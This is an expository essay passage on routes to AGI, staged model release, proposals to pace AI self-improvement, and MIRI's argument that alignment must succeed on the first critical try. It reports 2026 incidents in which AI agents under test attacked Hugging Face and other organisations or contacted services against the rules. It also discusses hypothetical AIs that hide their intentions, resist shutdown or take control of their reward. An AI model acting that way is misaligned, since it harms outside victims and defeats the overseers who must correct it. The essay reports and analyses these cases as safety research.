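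In a 1997 American military exercise, Soar's software pilots flew about 700 simulated missions in 48 hours. They needed more than 5,000 rules, most of which people had written by hand after studying how real pilots work. Soar can learn shortcuts from the knowledge it has, but the approach's weak point is that people have had to supply most of that knowledge, and they would have to write far more for a system that did every job.

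Ben Goertzel's Hyperon is meant to get around this problem by combining several kinds of learning. Chace describes three in *Never work with children or animals … or humans*: neural networks, logical reasoning and evolutionary search. All three contribute to one large knowledge graph, which maps how objects, events and ideas relate. For instance, a neural network might recognise a cup of tea in a picture, a logic engine could infer that tilting the cup will spill the tea, and evolutionary search could produce ideas for carrying it.

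Goertzel has been working on versions of this design since the late 1990s. He told Chace that few people have copied it because the mathematics is complicated and the system is hard to scale. He believes a large enough effort could have brought machines past human intelligence by now. Nobody can check that, and Hyperon has no well-known result comparable to those of AlphaProof or V-JEPA 2.

Supporters of cognitive architectures run experiments, but they disagree with most of the field about what an experiment can show. If Goertzel is right that a mind works well only once nearly all its parts are in place, a poor score could mean that the design is wrong or just unfinished. Language-model developers rarely have this problem, because even their small models improve measurably when a change works.

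Whole brain emulation would copy a complete mind. Scientists would slice and photograph a preserved brain, trace every neuron and connection, and simulate the result. In their 2008 roadmap, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom pointed out that a detailed enough copy wouldn't require a theory of how intelligence works.

The largest complete wiring diagram of an adult animal's brain so far, published in 2024, maps the fruit fly's roughly 139,000 neurons. Philip Shiu and colleagues turned it into a simple simulation and correctly predicted which neurons would make a fly extend its mouthparts to feed. In 2025 another project mapped a cubic millimetre of a mouse's brain, with about 500 million connections. A human brain has roughly 86 billion neurons, some 600,000 times as many as the fly's. A wiring diagram also leaves out much that matters, including the exact strength of each connection and how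 it changes with experience. Biologists published the wiring of a worm with only 302 neurons in 1986, and researchers still can't reproduce everything the worm does.

Researchers can work toward brain emulation in steps, from worms to flies to mice, and compare each simulation with a living animal. That is a better check than anyone has for AGI. But an accurate simulation of a mouse would have only a mouse's abilities, and a simulation of half a human brain probably couldn't do half of a person's work. A project could make steady progress for decades before it had a system that could answer a question.

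## Releasing systems in stages and setting the pace

Language models became useful long before anyone could plausibly call them AGI, so developers have had to decide when to release each new one. Most large laboratories practise staged release, putting successively stronger systems into use and learning from each. They defend this as a way to make AI safer as well as to earn money. In 2026, after AI agents attacked outside organisations' computers during tests, the heads of several laboratories began to say that the field was moving too quickly.

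### The developers' case

OpenAI once expected AGI to arrive suddenly, when its systems went from solving toy problems to changing the world. If so, developers could learn little from early systems except caution. *How we think about safety and alignment* gives this as OpenAI's reason for holding back GPT-2 at first. The company now sees the first AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems. On this view, developers make the next system safe by learning from the current one, and deployment "aids rather than opposes safety".

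Staged release lets a company learn from users how people misuse a system and where it fails. OpenAI's *Our approach to AI safety* adds a political reason: everyone affected by AI should have a say in how it develops, and people can contribute more once they have used it.

Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, accused the company of rewriting its history. OpenAI had published GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months in 2019, starting with the smallest, so it was already releasing in stages when it supposedly believed in a sudden jump to AGI. Fortune (2025) reports that Brundage also objected to the new document's burden of proof, which he thought favored releasing a model unless there was incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger.

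He identifies a real gap in his second objection, since a company that believes it learns from releases can still need a rule for when to hold one back. OpenAI does list some intermediate options for riskier models, such as limiting them to trusted users, or releasing tools an AI has developed while keeping the AI itself private.

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) makes a different argument, which is more about research than release. It gives four reasons for doing safety research on the most capable models. The most serious problems may appear only in systems close to human level. Some safety methods work only on large models, including Constitutional AI, in which a model criticises and revises its own answers according to written principles. Researchers also need to see how safety methods change as models grow. And if large models turn out to be very dangerous, convincing evidence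 of this will probably have to come from large models.

Anthropic admits that building powerful models for safety research involves a difficult trade-off. It may speed up the technology that safety researchers are worried about, but if they refuse to do it, they may end up studying systems that no longer matter. Anthropic trained the first version of its model Claude in spring 2022 and initially used it for safety research instead of releasing it. It began to release Claude only after the gap with the best public models had narrowed.

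None of Anthropic's four reasons requires a public release, since a laboratory could study a powerful model privately. In practice, though, the models cost so much that a company needs customers or very patient investors. The argument isn't wrong just because it suits a company that wants to build these models anyway, but that is a reason to examine it carefully.

Google DeepMind's safety plan depends on an assumption that *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) calls approximate continuity. Under this assumption, general capabilities won't make large jumps as long as computing power, data and research effort increase gradually. Researchers can then test their safety methods on each system and find mistaken beliefs as capabilities improve, so they don't need methods that would work on an arbitrarily capable AI. They still need foresight, and they need a wider safety margin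 when improvements are less predictable.

The assumption is that capabilities improve smoothly relative to research effort, not calendar time. If that effort grew very quickly, capabilities could still change drastically within months.

### One cycle of release and correction

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company handled a model built to work on open-ended problems for long periods:

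1. OpenAI gave the model to a limited group inside the company. It already had a set of tests for models awaiting deployment.
2. The model failed in new ways that those tests had not captured. Because it kept working for so long, it had more opportunities to take unwanted actions.
3. OpenAI paused access to the model.
4. Researchers built new tests from the failures and improved the model's behaviour on long tasks. They also began monitoring whole sequences of actions, and gave users more ability to see and control what the model was doing.
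5. OpenAI restored limited access.

In a complete cycle, a wider release would follow if the corrections worked.

A limited release can reveal problems that tests miss because users give the model more tasks than testers do. Suppose a model does something harmful once in every 10,000 tasks. A laboratory that tests it on 1,000 tasks has about a 90% chance of seeing nothing wrong (0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.90). If a small group of users then gives it 10,000 tasks, the chance of at least one failure is about 63%. With a million tasks, the developer should expect about 100 failures. This calculation assumes that the tests resemble real use. If they don't, even a very large number of tests may miss the problem.

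This is also a reason to keep the early groups small. A developer who goes straight from 1,000 tests to a million tasks will learn about the failure only after it has happened many times.

Staged release works only if people notice each failure, trace it to the system responsible and correct it before the next step. Each failure must also do little enough damage that people can still respond to it. Anthropic warned in 2023 that noticing failures might be hard, because a world in which AI safety is unsolvable could look like one in which it is easy until very powerful systems exist. Correction takes time, because researchers have to find the cause, fix it and test the fix before a stronger system arrives. Even then, a lesson from a weak system may not hold for a strong one.

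### A company that planned to release nothing

Ilya Sutskever, Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy founded Safe Superintelligence in June 2024 with a plan to skip staged releases. The company's first product would be a safe superintelligence, a system far more capable than people. The founders said this would protect their work from short-term commercial pressure.

The plan would still have let researchers build and test a series of systems inside the company. It would also have avoided some drawbacks of staged release, since a company without products has no launch dates to meet and gives its rivals less to copy. But outsiders could not have found the failures that the company's researchers missed, and the first system released to the public would have been the most powerful one.

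Sutskever had moved away from the plan by November 2025. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he now placed more importance on deploying AI gradually and in advance, and that even a company aiming straight for superintelligence would have to release it in stages. He thought people needed to see powerful AI to grasp what it meant, because reading about it would not be enough. He pointed out that aeroplanes and the Linux operating system had become safer because people used them, found faults and fixed them.

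The comparison with aeroplanes depends on how bad the worst failure could be. A plane crash can kill hundreds of people, but afterwards investigators can study the wreckage and the industry can change its designs. If an AI escaped human control for good, nobody would be able to use what they learned to prevent it from happening again.

### Gradual progress and sudden jumps

Paul Christiano, a researcher who helped develop training from human feedback, made the best-known case for gradual progress in a 2018 essay on "takeoff speeds". His main argument is that many people are trying to build useful AI, so somebody will probably build a slightly worse version of any very powerful system first. That worse version would already have a large effect on the world.

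Christiano defined a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years means growing by about 19% a year, whereas the world economy now grows by roughly 3% and takes more than 20 years to double. His "slow" takeoff would therefore be the fastest economic change in history. It would give people some warning, but not necessarily ample time to respond.

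People who expect a jump in AI capability often point to human evolution. Humans are closely related to chimpanzees and have brains only about three times as large, yet only humans have built cities and spacecraft. They argue that a modest change in a machine might have a similarly large effect. Christiano replied that evolution wasn't selecting for the ability to build technology, so an easy improvement could go unused for a long time, whereas AI developers are looking for such improvements.

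Eliezer Yudkowsky has compared self-improving AI to a nuclear reactor, in which each splitting atom releases neutrons that split, on average, k more. After 100 rounds, the reaction falls to 37% of its original strength if k is 0.99, but grows 2.7-fold if k is 1.01. A tiny change in k can therefore determine whether the reaction dies out or runs away. Similarly, an AI might contribute little to its own improvement until it crossed a threshold. Christiano replies that an AI that is mediocre at improving itself should come before one that is excellent at it, so researchers would see the process begin.

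History doesn't settle the matter, because sudden jumps in technology are rare but do happen. The research group AI Impacts looked for inventions that suddenly advanced some measure of technology by more than a century of progress at the earlier rate, and found ten clear cases. One was the atomic bomb, which was far more powerful for its weight than any earlier explosive.

Recent AI results give some support to both sides. Epoch AI's capabilities index has risen in nearly a straight line since late 2024, as Christiano would expect. But the best score on ARC-AGI-3 went from below 1% to 62.7% in about six months, on the same standard harness. The abilities that matter most for staged release are dangerous ones, such as breaking into computers, and these may improve suddenly even when the overall trend is smooth.

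### Can correction keep up when AI does the research?

Developers increasingly use AI to build AI. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* defines recursive self-improvement as a system designing and developing its own successor without human help. The company wrote in June 2026 that "we are not there yet" and that it wasn't inevitable, but could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for.

Anthropic has published several measures of how far the work has progressed. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account of the company's plans, reports that Claude writes more than 80% of the code that goes into Anthropic's systems. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* cites the company's figure that a typical engineer there produced eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as two years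 earlier. In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic said that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised that work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings.

More code doesn't necessarily mean faster progress. Anthropic had reported no sustained doubling of its pace earlier in the year. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American that he didn't see cause for concern, and that progress might or might not speed up.

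METR's November study is newer and looked at progress directly. Its researchers spent 11 weeks on it and interviewed roughly 15 employees, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main estimate uses Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that the estimate is higher than the one Anthropic published with its Haiku 5.5 model because METR included newer, unreleased models.

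| Measure | Speed compared with the earlier pace | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times (range 1.3 to 3) | Infobae |
| Anthropic's index, with unreleased models | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) | Infobae |
| Other ways of analysing the benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 times | Lorica |
| With other laboratories' models included | 1.4 times | Lorica |
| Anthropic's estimate for Haiku 5.5 | 1.7 times | Infobae |

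METR is confident that faster growth in computing power did not cause the acceleration. It attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI, though it is very unsure of that figure. If that figure is right, AI accounts for 0.72 of the 0.9 increase in Anthropic's pace, from 1 to 1.9. Without AI's help, Anthropic would then be working at about 1.2 times its earlier pace.

The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* reports a much higher number from informal polls of employees, in which users of the company's best internal model said they were on average about 12 times as productive as without AI. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence. Even if the employees were right about their own tasks, the company would not necessarily move 12 times faster. If AI speeds up half the work 12-fold and leaves the other half unchanged, the whole job takes 1/2 + 1/24 of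 the original time, so it goes only 1.8 times as fast. The slow half might include waiting for training runs to finish or deciding what to try next.

The study's index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it could exaggerate real improvement. Progress between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow. On the other hand, automating more of the research could speed up progress further. METR had little confidence in its finding that there would be no major bottleneck over the next 12 months, because it had changed its mind about this several times.

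The redactions add to the uncertainty. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) acknowledges that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said that revealing what drove the speedup would show other developers how to go faster. This worry is reasonable, though he also acknowledged that the information was commercially sensitive.

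A simple model shows when the feedback loop would speed up. Suppose AI does all the research, at a rate proportional to the quality of its software, S. Let R be the total research done so far, and suppose S is proportional to Rʳ. The larger r is, the more each extra bit of research improves the software. Each doubling of S then takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before, so progress speeds up if r is greater than 1.

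| Value of r | First doubling | Second doubling | Third doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12 months | 24 months | 48 months |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| 2 | 12 months | 8.5 months | 6 months |

With r = 2, the sixth doubling would take about two months. A three-month safety review would fit between the early systems, but by the sixth doubling developers would have to skip it or delay the next system. Progress would still be smooth relative to the amount of research, so DeepMind's continuity assumption could hold even as its safety researchers ran out of time.

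Nobody knows the right value of r, and estimates from past software fall on both sides of 1. The model also leaves out the computing power that researchers need for experiments, which does not double just because the software does. METR found that people still lead most research at Anthropic and use AI mainly as an assistant, so AI is far from doing the research on its own.

Some observers think it could close soon. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. He quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who reads the study as showing that Anthropic has already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its safety policy. The extrapolation assumes that a trend about a year old will continue. Still, METR's researchers had not expected much acceleration, so the result should count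 for more than one that confirmed what they already believed.

### What the incidents of 2026 tested

A series of incidents in 2026 tested whether failures were visible, survivable and corrected in time. All involved agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks by using software tools. The worst began on 11 July, when OpenAI agents being tested on their hacking skills attacked the AI company Hugging Face. METR's August investigation found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part.

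| System | What failed | When people noticed or disclosed it | What the developer paused |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents in a hacking test | They attacked Hugging Face, which was not a permitted target, on 11–13 July | Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI linked it to its agents on 20 July | Training for deployment, for two weeks, and its largest planned training run until 28 August |
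| Anthropic models in hacking tests | They broke into three real organisations, in tests dating back to April | Anthropic disclosed the breaches on 30 July | Outside hacking tests and, for several weeks, some higher-risk training |
| OpenAI agent in training | It contacted an outside service against the rules | 20 September | The affected run, then other training, testing and use of its most capable models with tools |

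OpenAI's incident report and *Path to Astra* date the July attack and the pauses that followed. Anadolu Agency reported the Anthropic breaches, and Anthropic described its pauses in an August post on alignment and security. Press Trust of India reported the September case. The Associated Press linked the September pause to a different problem, in which agents had probed American government websites over the summer.

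Developers eventually learned of the failures, but not always quickly or before others did. Hugging Face disclosed the July attack four days before OpenAI found, on 20 July, that its own agents were probably responsible. That same day, OpenAI published its account of pausing and correcting the long-running model. At Anthropic, more than three months may have passed between the earliest breach and the announcement. Other incidents may have gone unnoticed or undisclosed.

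All the known failures were survivable. Dario Amodei of Anthropic says the Hugging Face attack hurt nobody and did minimal economic damage. But he worries that within 6 to 12 months, a similarly misaligned group of more capable agents could take over large numbers of computers across the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. This one executive's forecast depends on capabilities growing while alignment stays as poor as it was in July.

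The record on correction is the weakest. OpenAI paused, strengthened its controls, restarted its largest training run on 28 August and began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. Less than three weeks later, another agent broke its limits in training. Two weeks without deployment training, and a longer hold on one run, had not been enough to prevent it. The causes may have differed, so the incident doesn't prove that the earlier repairs failed.

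Testing also caught a problem before release at least once. Reuters reported in September that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

### Amodei's plan to slow the pace

By September, more than 1,300 employees of American frontier AI companies had signed the open letter "Pacing the Frontier". Fist and Khan's *Should we pace AI self-improvement* quotes the letter, in which the signatories ask governments to back international work on tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They are asking for the ability to slow down, which governments would need before they could enforce any particular speed. OpenAI and Anthropic expressed support.

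Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, went further and said that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models, because AI had begun to speed up its own development and the Hugging Face attack had shown what large groups of agents might do. In 2023, he had thought a pause made little sense because models then couldn't act coherently in the world. Using them to study the dangers of powerful AI would have been like experimenting on bacteria to understand human psychology. Current models can deceive people and attack computers, so researchers can now learn from studying them. He believes an extra year or two spent on alignment could greatly reduce the risk.

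He answers a common objection to pauses, that nobody knows what to do with the time. He also accepts Anthropic's 2023 premise that safety researchers need powerful models, and concludes that they should now spend longer with each one.

Amodei proposed three steps. First, companies would give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, which Anthropic immediately committed to. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where the law made cooperation difficult. Third, democratic governments would then seek agreement with authoritarian ones. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* notes that he also wants to restrict China's access to advanced chips so that a slowdown does not let China overtake the United States.

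In November, Amodei (2026) proposed a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* with five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside companies, a speed limit on self-improvement, and wider limits on the pace of development. The speed limit is a waiting period, initially 60 to 90 days, during which a significantly more capable model could not help improve future models. A government agency could extend it. Amodei compares the wait to a control rod in a reactor, a fairly direct response to Yudkowsky's picture of a runaway chain reaction.

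For now, Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait, with an exception for safety research. It also delayed pretraining its next model from November to January. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that the company used the extra time to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues, and that no incident prompted the delay. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that more than 100 employees moved to safety work.

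The length of the wait matters because Anthropic's models have followed each other closely. METR learned of three unreleased models that finished training in July, in August to September, and in September to October. A 14-day wait would cover only part of the gap between one model and the next. A wait of 60 to 90 days could give people time to study one model before it helped build the next. Neither wait would have covered the time between Anthropic's earliest breach in April and its disclosure in July.

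A law would also have to define what counts as a "significantly" more capable model and separate safety research from work on capabilities. Separating them is difficult because the same work can serve both. Anthropic has said that methods for making models helpful and honest are often commercially valuable.

Six researchers from METR, an outside evaluator, have had access to new Claude models since mid-October, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge*. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz welcomes this but complains that laboratories have not provided the full employee-like access they promised, partly because they want to protect trade secrets. Without that access, evaluators may have trouble telling whether a company is observing a waiting period.

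### The case for stopping

Other critics think going more slowly in a dangerous direction is still a mistake. The mathematician Olle Häggström compares AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. In his view, a driver who doesn't know where the edge is should stop, because slowing down a little doesn't help much.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calculates how long the 14-day wait might delay AI getting beyond Anthropic's control. If that happens after six more generations of Claude, the six waits add up to 84 days. He assumes that progress stops during each wait, but staff and older models would presumably keep working, so the true delay could be shorter. By the same calculation, waits of 60 to 90 days would add 360 to 540 days.

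Häggström considers disaster likely and judges the wait by how long it postpones that disaster. Amodei wants the wait mainly to keep people involved as one model helps build another, and he expects them to use the time to make the next system safer. Even a short wait could be valuable if researchers reliably used it to find and fix serious problems. If they don't know how to fix those problems, a longer wait helps only if it gives them time to learn how.

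Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, he thinks the benefits are large, and he believes developers can build it safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Mowshowitz replies that Amodei doesn't explain why he thinks Anthropic can build it safely, or how the company would realise that it couldn't. This is a fair objection, since some of the 2026 failures were discovered slowly.

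Häggström is among those who want a laboratory to stop and raise awareness even if its rivals continue. He thinks a company on course to destroy the world has a duty to delay this whatever anyone else does. The strategic objection is that a cautious company that stops may let a less cautious one take the lead. *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress*, from the research group Forethought, had anticipated this objection. It suggested that laboratories commit to a safe maximum speed, with an exception if keeping to it would put them behind a demonstrably less cautious competitor. The exception makes the commitment easier to accept, but several companies could each decide that the others were less cautious.

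A law would avoid that problem within one country. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed a permanent American ban on superintelligent AI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. The ban would still need a workable definition of superintelligence and a way to deal with development abroad.

### The case against slowing down

The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI supported Amodei's September essay, but Donald Trump rejected a slowdown because he feared losing the race, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". Alberto Romero, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, reports that China's Global Times also attacked the plan, as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and protect American dominance. The two governments whose agreement would matter most therefore objected for opposite reasons.

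The competitive worry has some basis. Amodei says that leading American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely lead Chinese ones by more than 6 to 12 months. Four six-week delays would use up most of a six-month lead. Freedom Bunker points out that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. Anthropic's own delay was also limited, since the company kept announcing stronger models during the autumn.

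Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the AI video company Argil, objects to giving regulators so much power. He argues that Amodei discusses aligning AI at length but never says how to align the officials who could shut it down. He also expects rules written for companies with large legal teams to protect those companies from competition. The proposed rules apply to the most advanced models, so most small firms might never have to follow them, but a start-up trying to catch up with Anthropic eventually would.

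Some academics doubt the alarm. Mark Riedl of the Georgia Institute of Technology has accused the big companies of jumping on a "hype train" about self-improvement. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares when Amodei published his first essay, and a company can benefit from telling investors that its technology is almost too powerful. METR's study makes it harder to dismiss the acceleration as marketing, but its estimate falls to 1.4 when it includes other laboratories' models. The Council on Foreign Relations article, by contrast, says that Anthropic has understated the risks and the difficulty of controlling them.

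Elon Musk supported Amodei's call but expected research to continue at the same speed. He suggested that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, as Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports. This would reduce misuse, and a company could do it without waiting for its rivals. But it would also bring the industry closer to Safe Superintelligence's original plan, with companies using the strongest systems internally while the public sees only older ones. Anthropic has paused general releases of new frontier models while it gets better at detecting misuse. If it keeps training and using stronger models internally during the pause, outsiders will have less warning of what comes next, unless the evaluators inside the company can tell them.

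## Whether theory or proof should come before building

Staged release depends on people surviving each failure and being able to correct it. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that developers will eventually build an AI whose failure people can neither survive nor correct, and that experiments on weaker systems won't have prepared them for it. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, researchers need a much better theory of these systems before building the most powerful ones. None of the largest laboratories is waiting for such a theory, but several research programmes have tried to develop one, or at least to prove what a particular system will do.

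### One critical try

Yudkowsky and Soares set out the argument in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Both are leading figures at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which was still the Singularity Institute when Goertzel attacked its "Scary Idea" in 2010. MIRI's *The Problem* (2025), an introduction written independently of the book, fills in several of the steps. In outline:

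1. AI will not stop at human ability. Once developers reach that level, they will probably soon reach superintelligence.
2. A superintelligence will pursue goals persistently, because long and difficult tasks require a system that keeps finding ways around obstacles.
3. Current training can't reliably give an AI the goals its developers intend. It shapes outward behaviour, and many different goals can produce the same behaviour.
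4. A superintelligence with the wrong goals would have reason to stop people from changing it or shutting it down, and it would be able to.
5. Developers can safely test only systems too weak to do this, and what they learn from those systems will not carry over well enough to the first one that can.
6. Alignment therefore has to work on the first critical try, because nobody can correct the first system able to take over once it has done so. With today's understanding, it will almost certainly fail.

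MIRI's research leaders put the chance of human extinction above 90% unless governments respond aggressively and soon.

MIRI supports the first step with the history of Go. Within a year, programs went from never having won a match against the weakest professionals to never losing one against the strongest. Chess programs took decades to go from beginner to champion, though, so progress isn't always that fast. For the second step, MIRI uses the chess program Stockfish, which changes its plan whenever an opponent blocks it but never stops playing to win, and needs no human-like desires to do so. For the third step, it uses evolution, which selected people only for leaving descendants but gave them a taste for sugar and fat that once led them to nourishing food and now leads them to junk food.

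The argument applies however gradually AI improves, because there could still be a first system that people can't overpower.

In *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (2026), Yudkowsky compares the problem to launching a space probe. NASA built its Viking 1 Mars lander to accept software updates by radio so that engineers could fix problems after launch. In November 1982 they sent an update to protect the battery, but it accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, and they never regained contact. Similarly, people can correct an AI system only until a mistake disables their ability to retrain it or switch it off.

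His second example is the Mars Observer, which NASA lost in 1993, three days before it was due to enter orbit. The likely cause was fuel vapour that had leaked into the pipes over 11 months in zero gravity. NASA knew the physics and could test equipment in vacuum chambers, but no test on Earth reproduced those 11 months.

These cases show that a project with one try can fail despite careful preparation, but they don't show how likely failure is. Yudkowsky also discusses Germany's invasion of France through the Ardennes in 1940, when France had only one chance to get its defences right. In the discussion of *Irretrievability*, a reader pointed out that Germany had only one chance too, and its plan worked. The odds of failure depend on how well people understand what they are attempting. Yudkowsky agrees, and thinks AI researchers understand their systems far less well than NASA understood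 space.

### Learning something and learning enough

Supporters of trial and error mostly reject the fifth step, that lessons from weaker systems won't carry over well enough. Paul Christiano accused Yudkowsky of conflating the claim that alignment must work on the first critical try with the claim that researchers can't learn anything about it beforehand. Yudkowsky says he never made the second claim. Other readers of his essay narrowed the dispute to whether researchers will learn enough before that try, which is a question of degree that analogies can't settle.

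In an example from an online supplement to the book, you are thinking of making your colleague Bob the dictator of your country, and you test him by making him the mock dictator of a town. He behaves well, but the townspeople are watching and can still throw him out, so the test can't show what he would do with an army.

An alignment researcher answered this in the discussion of *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*, arguing that in reality there would be many Bobs, each more capable than the last. One might do an intern's work, later ones would manage teams, and eventually one might run a town for real. For the test to fail completely, every Bob would have to hide its intentions perfectly while still making mistakes at other tasks. The researcher expects to see increasingly large failures well before any could be fatal. They also doubt that an alignment method would work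 one day and fail completely after a 16-hour training run.

Critics replied that a system too weak to take over has a good reason to behave, and that this reason disappears once it is strong enough. Researchers might also fix the misbehaviour they can see and take the drop in detected cases as progress, without knowing what they had missed.

A simple calculation shows why the two sides find each other's arguments unconvincing. Suppose a safety method has a 95% chance of carrying over from each generation of AI to the next. Over ten such steps, the chance of at least one failure is about 40% (1 − 0.95¹⁰). But if people can repair any failure in the first nine steps, only a failure in the last can be fatal, and the risk is 5%. Yudkowsky objects that the last step differs from the other nine, so success in those nine is a poor guide to it.

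The incidents of 2026 partly support the alignment researcher's prediction. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face long before any AI could take over the world, and people noticed. But those agents were not good at avoiding detection, so the case is weak evidence about systems that are. The researcher also conceded that people might see the warnings and explain them away.

### AIXI

One way to depend less on extrapolation is to work out what an ideal intelligent agent would do, and then study how real systems differ from it. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter published the best-known definition, AIXI, in 2000. The agent takes an action a, receives an observation o and a reward r, and repeats this until step m. At step k it chooses:

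aₖ = arg max(aₖ) Σ(oₖrₖ) … max(aₘ) Σ(oₘrₘ) [rₖ + … + rₘ] Σ(q) 2^(−ℓ(q))

AIXI chooses the action that leads to the highest total reward, averaged over every computer program that could be running its world. In the last sum, q is any program that would produce both what the agent has observed so far and the future it is considering. ℓ(q) is the program's length in bits, and each extra bit halves its weight, so simpler explanations count for more. The alternating "max" and Σ signs mean the agent picks its best action at each step and averages over how the world might respond.

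For example, AIXI might have one choice left, between two levers, with only two programs that fit everything it has seen. In the 10-bit program, the left lever gives 1 point and the right gives nothing. In the 12-bit program, the right lever gives 3 points and the left gives nothing. The two extra bits cut the second program's weight to a quarter of the first's, so AIXI gives the programs probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. The left lever's expected reward is 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 points and the right's is 0.2 × 3 = 0.6, so AIXI pulls the left one. If the right lever gave 5 points in the second program, its expected reward would be 1 point and AIXI would pull it.

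No computer can carry out the full calculation. There are infinitely many programs, and some run forever without producing the next output. Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can identify which programs will never finish. Hutter also defined a version that considers only programs up to a set length and running time, but the work doubles with every extra bit of length. With a limit of 100 bits, there are about 10³⁰ programs to try. In 2011 Joel Veness, Hutter and colleagues published a much rougher approximation that learned a few simple games, including a version of Pac-Man.

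AIXI defines intelligence but doesn't make an agent safe. An agent that maximises its reward would take control of whatever supplies the reward if it could. AIXI is also separate from the world it reasons about. It models possible worlds as computable programs, but AIXI itself isn't computable, so none of those worlds contains an exact copy of it. It therefore can't properly represent the possibility that an action will destroy the machine it runs on. Any real AI is part of the world, so a theory of safe AI would have to cover agents that can reason about themselves.

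### An agent that reasons about itself

MIRI made this its main subject in 2013 and called the field agent foundations. One of its early problems concerns an agent that acts only after it has proved the action safe. The agent wants to build a more capable successor that follows the same rule. It can't check the successor's actions one by one because it doesn't know what they will be, so it needs to prove that any action the successor proves safe really is safe. If both use the same system of logic, the agent has to prove that its own proofs are trustworthy.

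A consistent agent can't have a general proof that its own proofs are reliable. The logician Martin Löb showed in 1955 that if a system can prove "if there is a proof of P, then P is true", it can also prove P. An agent that could prove "if there is a proof that 1 = 2, then 1 = 2" could therefore prove that 1 = 2, and from that it could prove any action safe.

An agent that relies on proof can vouch for a successor that uses a weaker logic, but that successor can then vouch only for one whose logic is weaker still. If the first agent starts with ten layers of trust, its successor has nine and its tenth descendant has none. Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described this obstacle in 2013. In 2016 Scott Garrabrant and colleagues at MIRI found a partial way around it in *Logical Induction*. Their algorithm assigns probabilities to mathematical statements instead of waiting for proofs, and it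 gradually learns to trust its own future judgements. A computer can run it in principle, but far too slowly for practical use.

Today's language models don't prove theorems before they act, so the obstacle doesn't apply to them directly. The question behind it still matters in practice, because laboratories already use AI to help build and check the next model. Yudkowsky says outsiders have misunderstood what the mathematics was for. He writes that MIRI never expected to get everything right by pure theory and always knew that mathematics can't prove an AI safe. That differs from Goertzel's 2010 account, in which the institute's supporters demanded a provably safe design.

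### Proofs about a model of the world

Other researchers do want proofs, though of a limited kind. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) propose that developers of sufficiently dangerous systems should have to show that those systems are safe, as makers of aircraft and nuclear plants do. Their co-authors include Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark.

They think testing alone can't provide enough confidence. For example, OpenAI and outside experts tested ChatGPT's underlying model for months, but users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release. Testers would need about three million miles without a failure to be 95% confident that a self-driving car fails less than once in a million miles. Even then, the result might no longer hold if other drivers began to behave more aggressively around driverless cars.

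A guaranteed safe system has three parts besides the AI itself:

- The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI's actions affect the world.
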